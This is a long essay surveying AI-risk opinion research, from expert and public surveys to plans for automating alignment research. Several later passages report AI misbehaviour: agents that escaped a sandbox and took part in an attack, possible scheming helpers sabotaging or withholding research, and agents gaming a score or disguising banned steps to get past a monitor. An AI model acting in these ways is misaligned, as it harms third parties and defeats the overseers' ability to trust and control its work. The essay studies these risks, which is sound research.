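For *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data so that they could not quietly pick the most convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared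 how worried the groups were about different risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must reduce fear of bias. However, Hoes and Gilardi measured what members of the public said soon after reading a few headlines. They did not test the effect of months of such coverage, or whether people act on their concerns. The critics were also worried about legislators, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. A minister can be equally concerned about two risks but have time for only one bill, and the experiments did not test this kind of trade-off.

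### A third of the budget

In October, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Earlier letters and surveys had mostly called for more safety research without saying how much.

Their argument was largely about lead time. They thought people had to take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans in many critical areas within the current decade or the next. Some of the technical problems were unlikely to disappear as systems became more capable. Researchers did not know, for instance, how to oversee a system whose work was too complex for people to check, or how to tell what was happening inside it. Society had taken decades to confront climate change, and they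 feared that an equally slow response to AI would come too late.

The proposal would have greatly increased spending on safety. The revised version, published in *Science* in 2024, included an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. If spending was divided in roughly the same way, a third would be 11 to 33 times the existing share. Publication counts are a crude guide to budgets, and in July 2023 OpenAI had already promised its new Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

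They did not base the fraction on an estimate of what the work would cost. It is also unclear what would count toward it, since companies already trained their chatbots to refuse harmful requests and could have relabelled much of this product work as safety. A sudden increase in funding might also have attracted the rewritten grant proposals that Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned about in 2006. That risk was smaller in 2023 than in 2006 because researchers could test ideas on real systems and more people had relevant training. By including ethical use, the proposal also covered the harms that critics accused its supporters of neglecting.

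### What 2,778 researchers said that October

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again in the same month. Grace and colleagues invited authors from six leading venues, up from two in 2022. This table compares the answers from the two surveys.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply (HLMI) | by 2060 | by 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | by 2164 | by 2116 |
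| Gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | 48% | 38% |
| Mean probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Society should prioritise safety research more or much more | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 58% | 54% |

The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved only one year earlier. The change in respondents probably doesn't explain the larger shift, because people from the two original venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's in the comparisons Grace and colleagues made.

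But forecasts for specific tasks changed little. Respondents expected AI to manage the 32 tasks included in both surveys an average of one year earlier than before, and for 11 of those tasks the expected date became later. Researchers seem to have revised their general impression of how far AI was from matching people much more than their predictions about individual abilities.

During a year of famous warnings, the surveyed researchers greatly changed their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, but they did not come to see it as more dangerous. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. On the one question about long-run outcomes in general, that share had fallen by ten percentage points since 2022. Support for more safety research was almost unchanged.

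The survey also gives a rough idea of how many researchers sympathised with the pause letter. AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The question was about progress worldwide, so someone who wanted a short pause for only the largest models might have chosen any answer.

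When AI Impacts asked about 11 possible harms over the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86% of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme concern. As a group, respondents who gave alarming probabilities of extinction evidently still worried about more ordinary problems.

### Dietterich's objection and the reply

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had signed the 2015 letter, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. For some, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

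He was right that the question on long-run outcomes assumes HLMI will exist. Someone who gives a 5% chance of disaster if HLMI exists, and a 50% chance that it ever will, sees a total risk from HLMI of 2.5%. But the questions that asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction did not include that assumption, and their median was also 5%, so the assumption can't have produced the headline figure.

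Even a question that doesn't assume danger can suggest it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replied that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points make an error of that size unlikely among AI researchers, though a smaller one could still matter.

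Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face and one of Bender and Gebru's co-authors, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited people from the main AI ethics conferences to take its survey. She had ignored her own invitation, and suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to answer. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders worried about extinction.

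Grace's main defence was that the invitation, like the one in 2016, offered money and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She accepted that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

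Grace's best evidence came from respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so the result did not come from committed worriers replying in large numbers. But their answers also support another of Dietterich's complaints, that most respondents had not carried out a careful risk analysis. Dietterich wanted funders to pay for research that assessed each risk and benefit properly. Grace likewise wrote that the forecasts were rough estimates, and often a better reason to analyze the risks urgently than to act on the exact numbers.

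## 2024 to mid-2026: what experts and the public each think

The best-known results of three large surveys of AI experts, published between April 2025 and September 2026, seem to conflict, mostly because their questions differed. In one, 56% of experts expected AI to have a good effect on the United States. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the third, about half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad. A change of mood is unlikely to explain the difference, since all three teams collected their answers between June and December 2024.

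### Hopeful experts and a worried public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew recruits its public panel by randomly sampling home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. It couldn't do the same for experts because no full list of them exists. Instead, it sought out authors and speakers from 21 conferences on technical research, business, policy and ethics, and the expert results describe only those who replied.

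| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More worried about too little government regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
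| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public was, but they trusted the companies building it only slightly more. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private firms. An expert's optimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that he or she thinks AI will become safe without deliberate effort.

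In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

In two polls, many Americans said AI might destroy humanity. YouGov asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely this was, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for Politico in September 2026, in a week when warnings from AI company staff were in the news. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

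The 53% is a share of people, while the 10% is the probability that the median AI researcher gave for extinction or a similar outcome, so the two figures don't mean that the public is five times as frightened. YouGov offered its respondents phrases to choose from, while AI Impacts asked for a number. Somebody who calls extinction "somewhat likely" probably means more than 10%, so the public may well be more alarmed, but these polls can't show by how much.

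### What the 3% measured

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 replies, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations.

Most questions listed possible answers, but one was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies into about 50 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while existential risk got 3.4%.

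The 3.4% depends partly on how finely the team divided the replies. It used separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One reply in the safety category, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", clearly expressed urgency but apparently didn't count towards the 3.4%. Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives at most 12%. Combining other categories in the same way shows that nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some kind of bad, excessive or careless use. On any reasonable count, most researchers named something other than losing control of AI.

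This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person's greatest worry need not be the worst thing they think possible. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance and still name deepfakes, which already exist. The AI Impacts respondents answered in a similar way. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the survey of December 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

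O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The second criticism is unfair, because AI Impacts also asked how much concern various ordinary and extraordinary harms each deserved. The first has some merit, because a researcher who has no idea how likely extinction is must still type a number or skip the question. The open question avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish somebody whose second-greatest worry is extinction from somebody who thinks the idea is nonsense.

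They take their results to mean that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. Other answers give this some support, since 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. But 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, which fits poorly with seeing AI as a normal technology. The survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), and also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

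### The fourth AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed responses from 1,580 people. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at such venues than they used to.

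The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, so the large, unexplained gap between the answers to the two questions remained.

The median probability that respondents gave to extinction or similar disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when fairly few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The 26% who gave at least 25% may be a more informative result.

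The series is most useful for the question about safety research, because AI Impacts has changed its sample much more than its wording. It kept the 2016 definition of safety research in 2022, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questionnaire as nearly identical to the 2022 one.

| Survey | Wanted more or much more safety research | Respondents | Response rate | Source of the sample |
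|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 48% | 352 | 21% | Authors at two machine-learning conferences |
| 2022 | 69% | 738 | 17% | Authors at the same two conferences |
| 2023 | 70% | 2,778 | 15% | Authors at six venues |
| 2024 | 72% | 1,580 | 10% | Authors at six venues |

Nearly all the growth came before the summer of 2022. The rise of three percentage points since then is too small to mean much, given that the response rate fell from 17% to 10%. Perhaps most of the people who could be persuaded already had been by 2022.

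Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting slower progress. When asked which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose slower, 29% the current speed and 34% faster. If these proportions hold across the whole sample, at least 38% wanted more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down.

Researchers give higher probabilities and earlier dates for catastrophe when the definition includes less severe harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that MIT researchers published in June 2026, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale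 damage to democracy or privacy. A severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

The panel's forecasts bear on urgency because safety research that takes more than five years to produce results will come too late for anything that happens by 2030. The panel also expected cost-effective countermeasures to reduce all 24 risks, though five would stay above 10%.

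### AAAI in 2009 and 2025

In 2009, an AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale, and wanted to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable. In 2025, the association published a report on the future of AI research by another panel, led by its president, Francesca Rossi. This time the panel included a survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of the survey's 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Seventy-seven per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. About 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to fully control AGI systems.

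As in 2009, AAAI's researchers were sceptical about the most dramatic forecasts and preferred practical work on reliable systems. But the new panel published percentages that readers could dispute, which the 2009 panel had not done. The earlier panel had also treated AGI largely as a preoccupation of outsiders, whereas it was now reasonable to ask researchers whether to stop developing it.

Someone can believe that current methods will never produce AGI and still expect a better method next year, so the answer about scaling is not a prediction of when AGI will arrive. If AGI does need a breakthrough, safety researchers probably have more time. But the need for a breakthrough also worsens what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness, because research on today's language models may not apply to whatever replaces them.

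Opposition to a halt is also a poor measure of urgency. "Fully" is a demanding condition, and a researcher could think safety work extremely urgent and still want to keep building the systems it studies.

In a much smaller survey in October 2026, 52% of 103 researchers thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and 46% thought current methods were or might be enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than a fifth said AGI already existed. These results might reflect a real change since AAAI's survey, but the question was different and the sample was too small for us to be sure.

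### Why informed people disagree

Experts who are not worried about AI may be unfamiliar with the arguments for concern. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea, part of Stuart Russell's argument, that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources and stay switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a tool people can control and the other that it is an agent they may not be able to control.

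Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes this to mean that most researchers are unworried because they haven't studied the question. That may be partly true, but some may not have studied it because they already thought an AI takeover was silly. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most AI Impacts respondents thought Russell's argument pointed to an important problem, whether or not they knew the term.

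The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI risk to examine the question, and published the results in 2024. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting other events, gave 0.12%. After weeks of exchanging arguments, neither group had moved much towards the other.

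The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points between the two groups by about one point. This is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a clear sign, because if people who tried hard to find one found nothing better, an event that alarms one group before 2030 will probably leave the other fairly calm.

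The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. For a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. So a good part of the dispute was about timing, which matters more to somebody deciding whether to start work now than to somebody asking whether AI is dangerous.

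The same institute also runs a larger panel of experts, who disagree widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The institute also asked the experts what share of the panel would later say that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, and the average answer was 23%. Wladawsky-Berger, like many others, misreads this as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute corrected the same error in its own report after a critic noticed it.

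In a 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows one way this can happen. Its forecasts concern a measure from METR, a group that tests AI systems: the longest software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but when asked directly, the median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037.

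The experts may have had a reason to expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may not have compared their two answers. Software tasks are a narrow measure, so an expert who underestimates scores on them could still be right about how soon AI will become dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that some abilities appear abruptly, which is a reason for caution about all such forecasts. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

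### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case against treating superintelligence as an emergency. By "normal" they meant comparable to electricity and the internet, which both changed the world over decades.

They first distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products and getting those products adopted. Methods can improve very quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because they have to retrain staff, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, since owners first had to redesign the buildings around them.

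Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a machine's power, rather than its intelligence, makes it dangerous. People don't usually give a system control of something important until it has proved itself on something less important, and they have many ordinary ways of limiting machines, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safe devices. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected society to have time to notice and correct problems, and they considered catastrophic misalignment speculative.

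They wanted a different kind of safety work. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so they thought it a mistake to rely on the model's good behaviour. They preferred later defences, such as the recipient's spam filter. They mainly recommended resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen harm and recover from it.

This resembles Rodney Brooks's forecast of gradual progress but improves on it considerably by explaining why the change should be gradual. The explanation could fail for AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research on the day it finishes training, whereas a hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system.

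Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees expected AI agents to change gradually from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies.

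Company researchers' expectations deserve attention because they see unpublished systems before anyone else, but also some discounting because they have money and careers invested in AI being momentous. The interviews can't show how much either factor shapes their views, and the 25 people chosen for them are not a representative sample of the field. The interviews do suggest that a survey of university researchers, like that of O'Donovan and colleagues, will find less worry about an intelligence explosion than a survey of company researchers would.

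An incident in July 2026 partly tested the argument. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment during a security test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face. Slow adoption by customers offered no protection, because the harm came from the developer's own test. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that isolation and monitoring failed, and that they recommend improving both. But the incident counts against their expectation that people will keep unproven AI systems away from anything important.

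### A proposed prohibition, and 2% of the papers

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did politicians, religious leaders and celebrities.

The 2023 extinction statement had made no specific demand, and the pause letter had called for a six-month pause. The superintelligence statement called for a ban with no time limit, so when it ended would depend on safety research. If governments enforced the ban, it would hardly matter how long that research took, but without enforcement the research would be as urgent as before. The statement also did not say how anyone would recognise a scientific consensus. Most of AAAI's respondents had rejected a halt with a similar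 condition, although they were asked about AGI, a less extreme target than superintelligence.

Safety remained a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of the AI articles published between 2018 and 2023 concerned safety. The number of safety articles published each year had grown severalfold, but the rest of the field had also grown quickly. AI Impacts surveys people who publish AI papers, and 72% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Some of them could have worked on safety themselves, though funders and employers also influenced what they worked on.

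## 2023 to 2026: leaving safety work to AI systems, and acting on thin evidence

People who wanted to put off safety research had usually argued that nobody knew what a dangerous machine would look like. A newer argument for delay is that if AI systems will soon be able to do research themselves, they might later finish in a few months work that would take people ten years, so people who struggle through it now may be wasting their time. I. J. Good had hoped in 1966 for an ultraintelligent machine that would tell people how to control it. Those who revived his idea in the 2020s wanted a system only about as good at safety research as a human expert.

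### Superalignment

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike announced a new team that would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. They thought superintelligence might arrive before 2030.

At the time, companies made chatbots behave partly by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Sutskever and Leike expected this to fail with systems much cleverer than people, because people would not be able to judge those systems' answers reliably. They planned for their team to first build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of computing power to help align more capable systems.

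To make the first automated researcher safe, the team planned to use AI to help people check work that was too hard for them to check alone. It would also study how models trained on tasks people can check behave on tasks they can't, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. It would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

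The plan deferred most of the research, but people had to start some of it immediately. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, describes the intended AI researcher as "trustworthy", and people had to make it trustworthy themselves.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. One said nobody had defined the promise, which could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that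 safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. They said OpenAI needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each model, and they emphasized testing models under development.

The team lasted ten months, so its failure is weak evidence about whether an automated researcher could work. It is better evidence of how hard it is to set aside enough computing power. A company that leaves safety work to AI systems has to give them a lot of it just when it is most valuable for building the next model. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its 2023 supply, which would have become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not provide even that amount.

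### Why a helper might be enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the idea in much more detail in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, on which he also gave a talk at Anthropic in April 2025. In his previous essay, *AI for AI safety*, he had called automating alignment research the most important use of AI for making AI safe. He borrowed Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

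Carlsmith's main argument is that building such a helper is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the helper and then use it for the remaining work, and people might be able to build the helper even if they could not build the superintelligence unaided. He used to ask how hard alignment would be for people working alone, but came to think this was the wrong question.

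He also worried that once companies could automate the research that makes AI more capable, safety research would fall behind if it still depended on a few people working at human speed. Automating safety research would then be nearly necessary, unless somebody slowed the capabilities research down.

If AI systems can take over safety research, people don't have to finish all of it before superintelligence arrives, only the part that makes those systems trustworthy. But they have to finish that part sooner, because the systems must be ready before companies use similar ones to speed up everything else.

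### Trust, checking and time

Relying on Carlsmith's helper is circular in a milder way than Good's hope, because people must be able to trust the helper before it can help them. It might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. It could then sabotage the research or withhold good work it could do. Carlsmith compares this to reviewing an employee's work. Someone who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail must review the work much more strictly than someone looking for honest mistakes.

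Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming. If AI systems capable of helping with safety research came soon, they would probably resemble those models and might not scheme either. This is a reason for hope mainly if timelines are short, when people also have the least time to prepare. He was willing to consider using research from AI that might be scheming, if people could check it thoroughly, but he thought the idea should scare everyone and that people should look for another plan first.

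The work also has to be checkable, and Carlsmith thought some types were easier to check than others. Work is easiest to check when somebody only has to see whether a number went up. Ordinary science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it by experiment and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to judge an answer just by thinking about it, and their record is much worse. He thought much of alignment research was ordinary science and some was conceptual.

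He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the checking. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know the subject can use the model to reach the same results. Methods that work there might also help people judge alignment research they could not judge alone.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues were less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They argued that leaving safety work to AI agents could go wrong even if none of the agents were scheming. On tasks that people are bad at judging, honest agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment, which might lead a developer to release a misaligned system. This is harder to guard against than scheming in one respect, because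 proving that the agents have no hidden aims would not solve it.

A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong suggested that capabilities research might be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can measure progress in capabilities by revenue and can usually try again after a failure. In alignment, they have to rely on human judgement and may not survive a serious mistake. If the reader is right, automated researchers would widen the gap between the two fields, even if both got faster.

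Carlsmith's last worry was that there might be too little time. He thought it would be extremely dangerous to do automated safety research frantically during an intelligence explosion, and that slowing AI development to gain time would remain valuable even with good AI helpers.

### Ten years of research in six months

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has AI researchers that work 20 times as fast as people, and six months to use them before somebody builds a system too dangerous to experiment on. They could do as much in those six months as people could in ten years, which sounds like plenty of time.

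But some of the work may not go any faster. A large training run still takes weeks, people still have to read the results, and some faults appear only after long use. Suppose this slow work makes up 30% of the time a human team would need. The other 70% takes a twentieth as long, so the whole project takes 0.3 + 0.7/20 = 0.335 of its original time. The overall speed-up is 1/0.335, or about 3, so the company gets 18 months of research instead of ten years.

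| Share of the work that cannot be sped up | Research done in six months, other work 20 times faster | Research done in six months, other work 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 50 years |
| 5% | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 30% | 18 months | 20 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 12 months |

Faster machines hardly help once the slow share is large. If the slow share is 30%, making the machines five times faster again adds less than two months of research, while halving the slow share to 15% adds 13 months.

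An early start on the slow work can help even more. A project might need ten years of human research, including three that nobody can speed up. If all of it were done inside the window, it would take those three years plus about four months for the rest, and would finish far too late. If people finished the slow part beforehand, the machines could do the rest in about four months, with time to spare. An early start doesn't help when serial depth, the need for some steps to follow others, means that the slow steps must wait for the machines' results.

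The prospect of automated research is therefore a reason to postpone experiments that a machine could design and run in an afternoon. It is also a reason to start long studies, develop trustworthy tests and train people to judge the results soon, rather than leave this work until the last six months.

It also changes the result of Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2015 calculation. In his direct model, an extra unit of work is worth less the more work is done in total before the deadline. If machines multiply the total by ten, a year of human research of the kind they can do loses nine-tenths of its value. His case for concentrating on early arrival also relied on people doing about ten times as much work if AI came late. If machines would do nearly all the work in the final months either way, the two totals would be similar. With his other median estimates unchanged, work aimed at early arrival would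 then be 0.33 times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, instead of 3.3 times. These results depend on the machines' research being as good as the human research it replaces.

### Raising a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tested a narrow form of automated safety research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study carried out mostly at Anthropic. They used agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults out of small, openly available language models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

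For each fault, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and sent the code to an AI monitor that rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents read one another's results before trying again.

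The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests. If a model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, with 1 as the maximum, the method had achieved (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that produced no improvement on just one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

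For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which presumably did well by chance. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison. Even so, the agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

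In a less publicised comparison that may matter more, Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas made no clear difference, so the agents did not seem to need an expert to tell them where to begin on problems of this kind.

The monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test or disguised a banned step to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. The rate is not high, but it includes only the cheating that other AI systems detected, and Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

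They also tried something closer to the Superalignment plan, in which a weaker model helps align a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's training was not a complete substitute for Anthropic's, because the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment and the audit covered only the same ten faults.

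### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the same model a task with no score to improve. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agents received only the research questions, six days, $3,000 worth of model use per paper, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

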